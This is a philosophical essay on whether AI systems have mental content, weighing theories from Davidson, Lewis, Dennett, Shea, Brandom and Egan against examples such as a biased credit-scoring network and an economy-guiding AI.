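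A single choice may not reveal how strongly someone believes something. Suppose a man ignored the dark sky and kept his credence in rain at 0.3, but dreaded rain so much that he assigned a utility of −20 to being caught in it without an umbrella. His expected utility of going without one would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, so he would take an umbrella, just as Nora does. From that choice alone, we couldn't tell whether he had responded to the sky. Watching him on a bright morning would help, since he would take the umbrella then too.

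Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that knowing more of a person's choices doesn't always help us work out what she believes. Davidson and Lewis both looked to Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory. It assigns a utility of 0 to anything that is bound to be true, and on this scale a person's preferences settle only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility. A product of 6 could come from a probability of 0.6 and a utility of 10, or from 0.4 and 15. In one of Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's examples, a woman called Karla considers two possibilities: that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. She might well think one more likely than the other. Yet even if we knew every choice she was disposed to make, we couldn't use Jeffrey's theory to work out which, unless there were no limit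 to how strongly she could prefer things.

Other decision theories do better on this point, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that each either makes demands that real people don't meet or requires information that the physical facts don't supply. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, defends Lewis and traces several common objections to misunderstandings of his theory. Lewis intended to apply charity together with rationalization, so he could say that Karla's evidence about the weather settles what her choices leave open. But then we must again ask what gives her evidence its content.

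### Living with more than one interpretation

Lewis accepted that in some cases there may be no fact about which of two interpretations is correct. The truth conditions of whole sentences may not settle the meanings of their parts. And sometimes no interpretation fits a person well, so several different compromises are equally good. His example is the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could fit all the principles perfectly and still attribute different beliefs to the same person. If someone proved this possible, he wrote, it would show that "we have not yet found all the constraints."

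Davidson was less worried about having to choose between acceptable interpretations. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson report that he compared it with choosing between Fahrenheit and centigrade. The comparison works if the interpretations record the same facts in different ways, as the two scales do: whichever scale we use, the same room is warmer. But the two readings of Nora differ on whether she expects to get wet. If it rains, her expectation after seeing the dark sky was correct on the ordinary reading and mistaken on the swapped one.

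Lewis's refusal seems right for Nora. There is surely some fact about whether she expects rain, so we think some further constraint must settle what she believes. It is much less clear that Lewis could say the same about the Economic AI. On the existence reading, Cappelen and Dever's argument has to show that the Economic AI has any contents at all, so we can't rule out the swap by assuming that it has definite ones.

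### Interpreting belief without action

Siantonas doubts that assessing action helps to fix content. He imagines an anthropologist walking with a man whose language she is still learning. The country has two similar kinds of snake, one common and harmless, the other rare and poisonous. A snake crosses the path. The man cries "Yorum!", stands still and signals to her to do the same. She would naturally conclude that "Yorum" means the poisonous kind, because freezing makes more sense if he believes he has seen a poisonous snake.

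Siantonas agrees that this is good evidence, but he distinguishes evidence about what a word means from the facts that make it mean that. In his view, the man froze because he knew the snake was poisonous, and that knowledge is what matters to the meaning. He holds that the correct interpretation of someone is the one on which she is best disposed to know things. This develops Timothy Williamson's idea that correct interpretation maximizes knowledge. Eklund notes that Cappelen and Dever's 2021 book also relies on Williamson's idea.

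A soldier called Miles provides a harder test. Most of his enemies wear yellow uniforms, and so do a few of his allies. During a battle, Miles shoots an approaching man in yellow, who turns out to be an ally. We would say that Miles believed he was shooting an enemy. An interpreter who chose between attributions by counting true beliefs might say instead that Miles believed the man was an ally and wanted to shoot an ally. Williams can answer that wanting to shoot an ally would be perverse, but this answer depends on assessing Miles's desires.

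Siantonas reaches the same verdict without them. Miles could so easily have been mistaken that even a true belief that the man was an ally wouldn't have been knowledge, so the interpreter gains nothing by attributing it. One objection is that the belief behind the shot was only that the man was wearing yellow, which Miles is in a position to know. Siantonas replies that beliefs are built from concepts that recur in other beliefs. Miles uses the same concept when he thinks that "those ones" are a threat to his comrades, or that Napoleon was one of "those ones" to Wellington. These thoughts are knowledge if the concept picks out enemies, but not if it picks out people in yellow.

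The same approach works for Nora. When she gets wet on the way to work, the ordinary reading attributes to her the knowledge that it is raining, while the swapped reading attributes the false belief that it is dry. We can compare these readings without asking what she wants. The bubble reading also does badly, because it attributes to Karl a false belief about most of the world.

If Siantonas is right, we can use contents to assess actions even though the assessment plays no part in giving states their contents. That would help a defender of machine content, since a system wouldn't have to act to have beliefs. But it would weaken Cappelen and Dever's case for the Economic AI, which relies partly on how well the system guides the economy. Siantonas also assumes that thoughts are built from recurring concepts, and someone would have to show that the machine's states have that structure.

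### Standards for creatures unlike us

Lewis took his principles from what he called our general theory of persons, a mass of commonplaces about how people's beliefs, desires and actions normally fit together. He thought the theory defines what beliefs and desires are, and that long experience has confirmed that human beings fit it. This gives some support to applying the principle of charity to Karl, but we have no comparable commonplaces about machines that guide economies.

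In postscripts to *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis added that we shouldn't interpret Karl purely as an individual. The role that matters is the one a state normally plays in creatures of his kind, and the state might not play that role in an exceptional person. Lewis allowed that if human brains differed enough from one another, the relevant kind might contain only Karl and merely possible variants of him. A one-off machine like the Economic AI may be in that position. If one of its states behaved strangely, we couldn't compare it with the same state in other machines to decide whether it had malfunctioned or had a different content from the one we supposed.

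The standards for desires are especially hard to transfer. Imagine an intelligent amphibian whose skin cracks in dry air. It leaves its burrow every day, and on dark mornings it takes a waterproof covering that also keeps moisture in. If we say that it expects rain and wants to keep the rain off, we attribute a sensible belief but a desire that is bad for it. If we say that it expects dry weather and wants to protect its skin, we attribute a sensible desire but a belief that conflicts with its experience of dark skies. Our standards for beliefs and desires therefore favour different interpretations. We might resolve the conflict by learning more about the animal, but not by asking what we would want in its place.

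We can at least ask what is good for an amphibian, but Cappelen and Dever's example doesn't suggest that anything is good or bad for the Economic AI. The AI's design, like a pump's, shows only what its engineers wanted.

The standards for evidence look easier to extend, since dark skies are a sign of rain whatever kind of skin one has. Siantonas applies his theory to a "Vatbrain", a replica of a human brain with no body that gets all its experiences from a simulation. He suggests that it thinks about virtual chairs, because it can know about those in its normal circumstances, but that many of its beliefs about the wider world are probably false. The Economic AI also spends much of its time in simulations, so by the same reasoning its states might be about the players in its internal games and not about real traders. If so, it would be a mistake to read them as opinions about the economy.

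Suppose another player in one of those games has bought in 60 of 100 rounds, sold in 30 and waited in 10. Given this record, a reasonable inductive method would assign 60% to Buy, 30% to Sell and 10% to Wait, so we would have a reason to reject the interpretation that swaps Buy and Sell. But this is a reason only if the system's input already represents the other player as having bought. If the input does so only because the engineers labelled it "Buy", its content is assigned, like the fuel gauge's.

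## Other answers to what content is for

We attribute contents in order to judge whether people are rational, but also to predict what they will do, explain why they succeed or fail, learn about the world from them and hold them to what they have said. Philosophers have built theories of content around each of these other purposes, and the theories can disagree about what a system represents, or whether it represents anything.

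SmartCredit, the bank's program that scored Lucie at 550, is simple enough to test these answers on. Suppose it prints "high risk" beside any score under 600, and that Lucie lives in a district called Eastside. Suppose also that the human assessors whose scores the network learned to copy marked Eastside applicants down by 100 points, although people there repay their loans as reliably as anyone else. The network learned to do the same, so Lucie would have scored 650 if she had lived elsewhere.

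This year SmartCredit labels 80 applicants "high risk". Fifty of them live in other districts and are unlikely to repay. The other 30, including Lucie, live in Eastside and would have repaid. If "high risk" means that the applicant is unlikely to repay (the repayment reading), the program was right about 50 people and wrong about 30. If it means that the bank's old assessors would have scored the applicant under 600 (the assessor reading), the program was right about all 80.

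### Predicting what a system will do

Daniel Dennett holds that we attribute content in order to predict behaviour. We could in principle predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits, or from its program if we had a copy, but it is usually far quicker to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then work out which move would be best. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and he holds that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way has beliefs and desires.

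In *Real Patterns* (1991), he explained why he thinks this is more than a convenience. He printed several frames of 900 dots, all with the same black and white bars but with different amounts of random noise. Someone can describe any frame by listing all 900 dots. If only 1% are out of place, giving the rule for the bars and listing the nine or so exceptions is much shorter. At 50% noise, no description shorter than the full list works. Dennett says that a pattern in some data is real if a description shorter than the full list exists, even if nobody has thought of it. He takes beliefs and desires to be patterns of this kind in behaviour.

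Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, class Dennett with Davidson as an interpretationist and stress how little interpretationism requires. On this view, a system can have beliefs without being conscious or intelligent, and no particular neuron or unit has to correspond to a belief, because the pattern is in the behaviour as a whole. So even if prediction gave us reason to attribute beliefs to SmartCredit, it wouldn't give the 13,483 in the middle of the network any content.

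For SmartCredit, though, the intentional stance achieves very little. If we assume that it wants to flag people who won't repay and knows who they are, we fail to predict 30 of the 80 labels. We could add the false belief that people in Eastside don't repay, or suppose instead that it wants to match the old assessors. Either attribution predicts all 80 labels, so we can't choose between them by how well they predict. Dennett could accept this, since he allows that two interpreters might attribute different beliefs to someone with no further fact about who is right. But we don't need either attribution, because "It copies the old assessors" describes SmartCredit's design and predicts the labels just as well.

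### Explaining success and failure

Suppose a rat has learned that the food in a maze is on the left. An experimenter moves the food to the right overnight, and in the morning the rat runs left. A full account of its nerves and muscles would explain why it ran left, but the same account would have been true if the food had still been there and the rat had found it. We explain the failure by saying that something in the rat's brain represented the food as being on the left when it was on the right. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) makes explanations like this the main purpose of content, and we can give them without asking whether the rat was rational.

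This purpose also helps with a puzzle of Jerry Fodor's, which Landau and Keren apply to AI models in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026). Dogs normally trigger a certain state in someone's brain, but in poor light a horse triggers it too. If the state represented whatever triggered it, it would represent dogs or badly lit horses, and the person would not be mistaken about the horse. One family of theories therefore holds that a state's content depends on its function. In older versions, evolution gives a state its function, but Shea holds that learning can too. Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact duplicate of a man created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Landau and Keren report Shea's view that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first but could acquire it as he learned from his successes and failures.

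SmartCredit learned in roughly this way, and its standard of success was closeness to the assessors' scores. By that standard it succeeded with Lucie, which favours the assessor reading. But the bank wanted the program in order to avoid bad loans, and Landau and Keren count design as another source of functions. By the bank's standard, SmartCredit failed with Lucie, and we would explain the failure by saying that it misrepresented her as unlikely to repay. We have to decide which standard matters before we can use Shea's purpose to work out what the label means.

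Unlike Dennett's, this purpose can give contents to states in the middle of the network. If the unit that Lucie pointed to is more active for applicants with large debts, and later units use its activity to produce good scores, then the 13,483 may represent large debts. A correlation with debt wouldn't be enough. Landau and Keren cite work by Gröger and colleagues showing that larger models have more chance correlations between their activity and any given property. Among millions of units, some will correlate with debt by chance without contributing to the scores. To test whether this one contributes, the engineers could change its activity and see whether SmartCredit got worse at scoring people in debt.

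### Using other people as evidence

Hartry Field, in *Mental Representation* (1978), and Stephen Schiffer, in *Truth and the Theory of Content* (1981), doubted that we need truth conditions to explain what people do. Perhaps we could explain why Nora picked up her umbrella by describing how her internal states affect one another and her movements, without saying what would make any of them true. They thought we need truth conditions because we use other people as sources of information. If a reliable friend is at the window and believes that it's raining, we can conclude that it's raining without looking for ourselves.

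A friend can have any number of beliefs, many of them new to us, so we couldn't learn one by one what each is a sign of. Once we assign truth conditions to her beliefs, we can apply the single rule that what she believes about matters like the weather is usually true.

SmartCredit has too few different outputs to need such a rule. The bank can record that 50 of the 80 people with the label (62.5%) were unlikely to repay. It would be more useful to record that, among people with the label, all of those outside Eastside and none of those in it were unlikely to repay. An auditor could use the same labels as evidence that the old assessors were prejudiced. Neither the bank nor the auditor has to decide what "high risk" means, just as a doctor can conclude from a rash that a patient has measles without thinking that the rash represents measles. If the patient turns out to have an allergy, the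 only mistake was the doctor's.

Cappelen and Dever discuss treating AI outputs in general like this, as evidence with no content. *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?* (Mścisławski 2022), a review of their book, summarizes the problems they raise. Someone can fool a network with small, carefully chosen changes to its input. Networks can also be biased, and outputs that have matched the facts only by coincidence don't justify trusting a network in new cases. But these are reasons for caution about any source of information, including a human witness. Cappelen and Dever also argue that there are no reasons or explanations without content. That matters to Lucie, who asked the bank for a reason. Still, the bank could tell her that most people with her score have failed to repay, and this would give her a reason, though a poor one, even if the score itself had no content.

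### Commitments and entitlements

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom explains content by starting from the social practice of making claims. When someone asserts that a bridge is down, she commits herself to that claim, and others can ask her for reasons, hold her to whatever follows from it, and repeat it on her authority. Everyone keeps track of which claims the others are committed to and which they are entitled to make. On Brandom's view, the content of a claim depends on what supports it, what follows from it and what it rules out. A parrot that squawks "red" at red things hasn't claimed that anything is red, because it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they aren't green.

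Chatbots are harder to classify than parrots. When a chatbot writes "The capital of France is Paris", readers can infer that Paris is in France and that Lyon isn't the capital, and the chatbot can adjust its answer if someone corrects it. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton calls this responsiveness to norms, and thinks it is enough for a chatbot to take part in linguistic practice. But he thinks chatbots lack ownership of norms, which requires treating one's claims as commitments one can be held to account for.

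SmartCredit doesn't even respond to objections. If Lucie says that people in Eastside repay their loans, it will print "high risk" again. The bank has to defend or withdraw the claim that lending to her is risky because she may not repay. If the label meant only that the bank's assessors used to mark down people like her, it might be true, but it would be no reason to refuse her a mortgage. So Brandom's purpose gives the label a definite content as a claim made by the bank, but it gives us no reason to credit SmartCredit with a claim of its own.

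### Content as the theorist's gloss

Frances Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014) gives content a more modest role. The vision scientist David Marr explained how we see edges partly by describing a mathematical function that cells compute from light intensity. Egan thinks the mathematical description is essential to the theory and would still be true if the same mechanism were in an environment where it didn't detect edges. She treats the claim that the cells represent edges as a gloss that connects the mathematics with the ability we wanted to explain.

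Different theorists can therefore use different glosses. Someone studying what frogs eat may say that a state in a frog's brain represents flies, while someone studying the frog's eye may say that the same state represents small dark moving things. On Egan's view, they can still agree about how the frog works.

SmartCredit computes a function from the numbers in Lucie's file to a score. The assessor reading would be useful to an engineer checking how well it learned from the old cases, and the repayment reading to a loan officer. Egan could accept both readings as glosses. The unit in the middle of the network also computes a function, but it needs a gloss only if one would help somebody explain what SmartCredit does. Whether useful description is ever enough for having content is a further dispute.

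### What a reader can come to know

In their 2021 book, Cappelen and Dever had a different purpose in mind, which they adapted from Williamson's idea that the correct interpretation of a person maximizes that person's knowledge. They explain the idea with a case about Alex, Bea and Ceres, to which we add some details here. Alex sees Bea standing by a window and, relying on a silly theory about faces, concludes that she is generous, plays the cello and was born in Lisbon. None of this is true of Bea, but by coincidence it is all true of Ceres, whom Alex has never seen or heard of.

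To make as many of Alex's beliefs true as possible, we would say that they are about Ceres. Three of them would then be true, and only the one about standing by the window would be false. But the three true beliefs would be lucky guesses, so Alex wouldn't know anything about Ceres. If the beliefs are about Bea, three are false, but Alex knows that Bea is standing by the window. Maximizing knowledge therefore gives the right answer, that Alex is thinking about Bea.

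This doesn't obviously help with SmartCredit, which may not know anything on any interpretation. Cappelen and Dever therefore appeal to the interpreter's knowledge instead. On their view, the right theory of an AI system's content is the one that lets people learn the most from reading its outputs. This is an early example of what they later called anthropocentric abstraction, since it keeps the connection between content and knowledge but drops the assumption that the knowledge must be the speaker's.

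Kripke's picture of reference is hard to extend to SmartCredit, because SmartCredit has no intention to use "high risk" as others have used it. The switch can help here. If the intention matters because it lets hearers learn from speakers, some other link to earlier uses of the words might serve the same purpose, and the old assessors' scores are an obvious candidate.

But if we simply count the labels readers can learn from, the assessor reading of "high risk" gives them the most knowledge. On that reading, a reader can learn something true from each of the 80 labels. On the repayment reading, 30 labels are false, and a reader who doesn't know about Eastside arguably can't gain knowledge even from the 50 true ones, since she could so easily have picked a false one. Choosing the assessor reading on this basis implies that SmartCredit made no mistake about Lucie. This is a bad result, because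 it makes the program accurate by changing the subject from borrowers to assessors.

Cappelen and Dever have a reply, because on their view, Mścisławski reports, what an AI system's output is about can also depend on its interpreter's aims. The bank wants to know who will repay, and doesn't much care what its former staff would have thought. But the auditor has different aims. If "high risk" means one thing for the bank and another for the auditor, the bank can say that SmartCredit was wrong about Lucie and the auditor can say that it was right, and they won't be contradicting each other. Mścisławski also notes that the book leaves open whether the knowledge to maximize is general or specific. A bank might learn a lot about borrowers as a group from the labels, but little about Lucie.

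The way engineers train a network raises the same problem about what its label means. Cappelen and Dever compare two rules for scoring a network's forecasts, the Brier score and log-loss, and lower scores are better on both. Suppose the bank retrains SmartCredit on actual repayments. If the network gives probability p that someone will default, meaning fail to repay, the rules are:

| | If the person defaults | If the person repays |
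|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (1 − p)² | p² |
| Log-loss | −ln p | −ln(1 − p) |

Suppose 100 applicants have similar files, 10 of them default, and the network is so crude that it can only give them all a 1% probability of default or all a 25% probability. The Brier scores add up to about 9.8 for 1% and 11.25 for 25%, so 1% is better under that rule. Log-loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. Its totals are about 47.0 for 1% and 39.8 for 25%, so 25% is better. If the bank prints "high risk" for any probability above 20%, whether all 100 people get the label depends on the scoring rule.

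If content is for increasing the bank's knowledge, the rule probably hasn't also changed what the label means. The bank wants to know about repayment either way, and one network is a worse guide to it than the other. On Shea's account, it is less clear whether the meaning has changed, because the two networks learned from different standards of success.

### A reader-free alternative and an objection

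According to Lederman and Mahowald, Cappelen and Dever propose that whether new text from a machine is meaningful depends on what someone could come to know by reading it, and think standard theories of meaning need revising to cover such text. Lederman and Mahowald argue that they can account for it without any revision. They start from the claim that a photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because of its causal connection to the original, even if the original blew into the photocopier by accident.

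Lederman and Mahowald extend this to new sentences with an imaginary program. It takes a sentence such as "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another drawn at random from its training texts. They say that if it prints "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, because the name comes from people's meaningful uses of "Plato" and the program reliably preserves the grammar of the original sentence. A program that chose each word at random might occasionally print an English sentence by a fluke, but they judge that this sentence would be meaningless.

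The name-swapping program is a difficult case for the reader-centred proposal. Its sentences seem meaningful, but nobody could use them to learn when anyone was born. Cappelen and Dever could answer that their principle selects a theory for a whole practice, and that readers can learn from English sentences only if names keep their usual references. But then the meaning of the program's sentences depends on their connection to English, as Lederman and Mahowald say, and not directly on what the program's own readers could learn.

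Their approach also suggests an answer about SmartCredit. If its labels inherit their meaning from the assessors' scores, they mean what the assessors meant. The assessors' low scores for people in Eastside meant that those people were bad risks. This was wrong, so SmartCredit's label for Lucie would be wrong for the same reason.

Mścisławski's main complaint about the book is that Cappelen and Dever never outline what they mean by content. He also thinks they don't sufficiently justify moving from one philosophical tool to another when the first runs into trouble. The complaint about content matters for the reader-centred proposal because people can learn from things that have no content, as when we learn about medieval droughts from tree rings. What readers could learn from SmartCredit's label may help us choose a content for it, but it doesn't show that the label, unlike a tree ring, has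 content.

### Where the purposes disagree about SmartCredit

| Purpose | What "high risk" means | Is it true of Lucie? | Does the unit in the middle have content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational assessment | Nothing, unless printing a label counts as acting for a reason | – | Only if its changes count as responses to evidence |
| Prediction | Either reading, though SmartCredit's design predicts the labels as well | Unsettled | No need for any |
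| Explaining success and failure | Assessor reading by the standard of training, repayment reading by the bank's | Yes by the first, no by the second | Yes, if later units use it in the right way |
| Evidence | No one thing, since the label is a sign of whatever it goes with | – | No need for any |
| Commitments and entitlements | Repayment reading, as the bank's claim | No | No |
| The theorist's gloss | Whichever reading helps the theorist | Depends on the gloss | A mathematical content, and a gloss if one helps |
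| The reader's knowledge | Repayment reading for the bank, assessor reading for the auditor | No for the bank, yes for the auditor | Only if someone can learn from it |

These purposes rarely lead us to attribute such different contents to people. Nora's belief that it will rain helps us predict that she'll take her umbrella and explain why she stays dry. It is also evidence of rain, and if she says what she believes, she is committed to it. Each purpose leads us to attribute much the same content to her, so talking about "the point" of content without saying which purpose we mean does little harm. With SmartCredit, however, we can't say whether the label was true of Lucie until we have chosen a purpose.

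This is a problem for Cappelen and Dever's first premise, which says that *the* point of contents is to allow for rational assessment. If contents have several purposes and none is more basic than the others, "the point of content" may fail to pick anything out, just as "the daughter of King Lear" fails to pick anyone out because he had three. Cappelen and Dever would need a reason for putting rational assessment first, and their earlier book put knowledge first.

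They could reply that different purposes suit different kinds of content. The point of attributing content to beliefs and desires may be to assess their rationality, while the point of attributing it to assertions is to keep track of commitments. For states like the rat's, which the rat needn't be able to reason about, the point may be to explain success and failure. Leighton recommends a similar approach to chatbots. He would ask in what senses, and for which purposes, they take part in language, and add a further requirement only when a purpose calls for it.

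This reply has some plausibility, since nobody expects a theory of what Lucie believes to also be a theory of what her bank has promised her. But it doesn't settle every disagreement in the table, because training and the bank's aims give conflicting answers within a single purpose. The reply also limits what premise 2 can establish. If a probability distribution plays the role of an assertion's content, we can conclude at most that it is the content of something like an assertion. An economist might learn a great deal from the Economic AI's outputs, and have good reason to say what they mean, without yet having any reason to think that a state inside the system is a belief with that content.

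## Whether being usefully described as having content is enough for having it

Suppose we grant Cappelen and Dever that rational assessment is the purpose that matters, and that the probability distributions serve it well for the Economic AI. Premise 2 then lets them conclude that the distributions are its contents. But a description can serve a purpose well without being true. Navigators can work out a ship's position by treating the stars as fixed to a huge sphere that turns round the Earth about once a day, without believing that the sphere exists.

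On the other hand, doing a certain job is sometimes enough to make something a thing of a certain kind. A rock that holds a door open is a doorstop, whatever it is made of. But pyrite that stands in for gold in a film is still pyrite. Premise 2 is plausible if having content is like being a doorstop, but not if it is like being gold.

### Convenience

Eklund contrasts AI systems with Swampman, the accidental duplicate of a man. Swampman seems to have thoughts with contents because he is so like us, whereas AI systems are less like us. Eklund adds that we can explain away the appearance that AI systems employ contents, because it is useful for us to treat them as if they did. If we would talk this way whether or not they had contents, our doing so is no evidence that they have any.

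One reply is that the usefulness needs explaining too. The navigators' method works because the Earth rotates and the stars are so far away that they lie in the same directions from everywhere on Earth. This explanation doesn't involve a sphere, so we can give up the sphere and keep the method. Alfred, the sceptic about machine content, needs a similar explanation for each machine. He can say that SmartCredit copies the bank's old assessors. He can again say that the engineers tuned the Economic AI to work while traders behave like the players in its games. That might explain, without appealing to contents, why we find its errors more easily when we think of its outputs as distributions over strategies. So this reply helps Cappelen and Dever only if Alfred's explanation leaves out something we need to explain.

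It is also useful to treat Nora as having beliefs, and nobody concludes from this that she has none. Eklund's remark about Swampman suggests that this is because she is like us, which gives us a reason, absent in the case of a machine, to credit her with contents. But her being like us is only evidence that she has contents. It doesn't show what having them consists in, or whether something very unlike us could have them too.

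Interpretationists answer Eklund's objection more directly, though their answer depends on which form of the view they hold. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, report two distinctions that the philosopher William Child drew. On the constitutive form, having a belief consists in being suitably interpretable as having it. On the non-constitutive form, a thing has a belief just in case it is suitably interpretable as having it, which leaves open why the two go together. Animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys, for example, but having a heart doesn't consist in having kidneys. (Child's other distinction, between pure and supplemented interpretationism, matters further on.)

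A constitutive interpretationist can agree that we attribute contents to a machine because the interpretation works, but deny that this explains the contents away. In her view, for a machine to have contents is for an interpretation that attributes them to work well enough. She needn't accept every convenient way of talking. Saying that his printer hates him may make a man feel better, but it doesn't help him predict or judge the printer.

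The non-constitutive form would be enough to show that the Economic AI has contents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on it because they only ask whether artificial systems can have beliefs. Cappelen and Dever also try to explain why the games and stock indices can ground contents rather than something else. Their explanation is that what the games and indices ground can play the right roles, and to defend it they seem to need something like the constitutive form.

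### Which explains which

Suppose someone was 66% confident of rain and left her umbrella at home. We can criticize her because she believed that rain was likely, but it would be odd to say that she believed it because we can criticize her. Similarly, a thermometer shows 39 degrees because a patient has a fever. The reading is an excellent sign of the fever but doesn't cause it. Perhaps our ability to assess a state is likewise only a sign that it has content, and something else gives it that content.

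An interpretationist could respond by comparing beliefs to money. A shopkeeper accepts a particular banknote because it is money, but notes of that kind are money because people generally accept them in exchange for goods. These explanations don't conflict, because the first is about one note and the second is about a kind of note. Similarly, the wife's belief explains why a particular criticism of her is fair, while the role of such states in how we assess people generally could explain why they count as beliefs.

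Cappelen and Dever's argument has this structure. The games and stock indices are supposed to explain why an output of the Economic AI has one distribution and not another, and the point of content is supposed to explain why having a distribution counts as having a content. (Whether the second explanation belongs to a higher level of theory, as they think, is a separate dispute.)

This view also doesn't require anyone to do the assessing. A hermit who believes that the river is rising is interpretable even if nobody ever visits him, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The comparison with money fails here, because a note that nobody accepted wouldn't be money.

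But the explanation of money works because we can describe people handing over goods for notes without first saying that the notes are money. Cappelen and Dever similarly have to say what rational assessment of a system is without relying on the claim that the system's states have contents.

### Circularity

On the existence reading, Cappelen and Dever's argument is meant to show that the Economic AI's states have contents, and it may be circular. They say that part of the point of content is to let us assess transitions between content-bearing states. But to find out whether the AI's internal changes are such transitions, we would have to know whether its states have contents. When Cappelen and Dever discuss the AI itself, they speak only of how well it configures itself to spot opportunities. That avoids the circularity, but we could also ask how well a self-adjusting pump configures itself,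 so this kind of assessment doesn't seem to require content.

A better reply borrows a method from functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do. Consider a machine that sells tickets for two coins each. It has two internal states:

| | Somebody inserts a coin | Somebody presses "return" |
|---|---|---|
| State A | Go to state B | Stay in state A |
| State B | Print a ticket and go to state A | Give back the coin and go to state A |

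We have to mention state B to say what state A is, and vice versa. This is harmless, because a machine has these states if it has any two internal conditions that are related to each other, and to the coins, the button and the tickets, as the table requires. We can check this without knowing beforehand which condition is A. The philosopher Ned Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that the simplest version of functionalism uses a table like this to define all of a system's mental states together, and describes the inputs and outputs in non-mental terms.

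Cappelen and Dever could treat content in the same way. They could say that a system has content-bearing states if there is some way of assigning contents to its internal states under which its outputs and internal changes are mostly reasonable responses to its inputs. This definition mentions contents only as part of an assignment we are looking for, so we don't have to know at the start which states have them.

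The method removes the circularity only if we can describe the inputs without attributing contents to them. We can do that with coins, but it is harder with inputs that are supposed to carry information about what another player has bought to the Economic AI.

Also, it is too easy to find some assignment of beliefs and desires that makes a system's behavior reasonable. We could say that in state B, the ticket machine believes it has received one coin and wants two before it prints a ticket. Printing a ticket when the second coin arrives is then reasonable. If that were enough for having beliefs and desires, the ticket machine would have them.

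### Playing the role of a content

The ticket machine suggests that being able to play the role of a content may be necessary but not sufficient for being one. Eklund asks a similar question about a language invented by Agustín Rayo. Its sentences are strings of "names", all of the same grammatical kind, and each string corresponds systematically to a set of possible worlds (complete ways things might have been). We can therefore associate every string with truth conditions, and the question is whether that makes the strings representations.

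Correspondences of this kind are easy to find. Ten books can stand on a shelf in 3,628,800 different orders, and we could pair each order with a different hypothesis about tomorrow's weather, but the order of the books would still not be a forecast. Eklund uses "superficialism" for the view that something represents if it meets minimal criteria, such as that we can match it with sets of possible worlds. He contrasts this with the view that something is a system of representation only if some possible thinker could use it as one.

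This second standard is more demanding, but the shelf could still meet it. A spy could use the order of the books to send weather reports. The books would then have assigned content, like the needle of a fuel gauge, and that content would come from the spy. So a set of states could meet this standard without having content in its own right.

Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, offer an interpretation of transformers, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer turns pieces of text into long lists of numbers and repeatedly transforms those lists. Giunti and Garavaglia interpret each position in a list as a property, and the number there as the value some object has for that property, and they describe how these interpretations change from one step to the next. They leave open the separate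 questions of what makes the lists represent anything and what gives them one content rather than another. Similarly, we could have a detailed and consistent interpretation of the Economic AI's outputs without having shown that the outputs have contents.

A defender of premise 2 can answer that playing a role takes more than fitting a consistent interpretation. Treating the books as weather forecasts doesn't help us understand anything we want to know about the shelf. The rock is a doorstop because it keeps the door open, and the Economic AI's distributions would be contents because they help us assess what the AI does.

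It still matters how much help they have to give. Pure interpretationism, in Child's terminology, is the view that being interpretable as having certain beliefs is sufficient by itself for having them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that some versions of it might imply that a thermometer has beliefs and desires. We could say, for example, that it believes the room is at 18 degrees and wants to let us know. Supplemented interpretationism adds background conditions. Dennett's version requires that attributing beliefs and desires explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. This excludes the thermometer, since the expansion of the liquid inside it explains everything it does. (Some critics think that the view is still too generous. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that it credits artificial systems with mental states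 too readily.)

We can supplement premise 2 in the same way. The new premise is that items are contents if they can play the role and no description without contents would serve as well. This is much easier to believe than the original, because it doesn't imply that ticket machines have contents. But it makes premise 4 harder to establish, because we now have to show that describing the Economic AI in terms of the distributions makes better sense of it than Alfred's description does.

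### A machine that looks up its answers

If they succeeded, they would have shown that the best interpretation of the system gives it contents. Would any state inside the system have contents too?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block maintains that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. Two systems could behave alike in all actual and possible circumstances even though only one is intelligent. His example is a machine that holds typed conversations. Its programmers write out every possible conversation of up to an hour in which the machine's side would sound sensible. When a person types something, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with exactly what the two have typed so far and prints the next remark from it.

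Nobody could build this machine, because even if the person had only ten remarks to choose from at each of 40 turns, the programmers would have to provide for 10⁴⁰ conversations. The example can still test pure interpretationism, because an account of what belief consists in has to hold for possible systems as well as actual ones.

Someone tells the machine that the sky is dark and asks whether to take an umbrella. It answers that rain is likely and that she should. We can easily interpret the machine as believing what it says about the rain. Dennett's condition excluded the thermometer but doesn't obviously exclude this machine, because we can predict its remarks far more quickly by asking what a sensible person would say than by searching through 10⁴⁰ conversations. A pure interpretationist could accept that the machine has the belief. Anyone who finds that incredible has to add a condition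 about what happens inside a system, and on that view being usefully interpretable isn't enough for having content.

Even if Block's machine as a whole believes that rain is likely, it's hard to find the belief inside it, because no state of the machine does what Nora's belief does. Nora's confidence that it would rain could lead her to take an umbrella, cancel a picnic and warn a friend. If she found out that the dark sky was only smoke, she would change her mind about all three. Block's machine stores its advice about the umbrella and its advice about the picnic in different conversations, so the programmers could delete one without changing the other.

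This isn't a problem for interpretationists, because their view doesn't require a believer to have any particular internal structure. But for the same reason, successfully interpreting the whole machine can't show that a state inside it has the content we attribute. So Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine a language model's internal representations separately from its dispositions to act.

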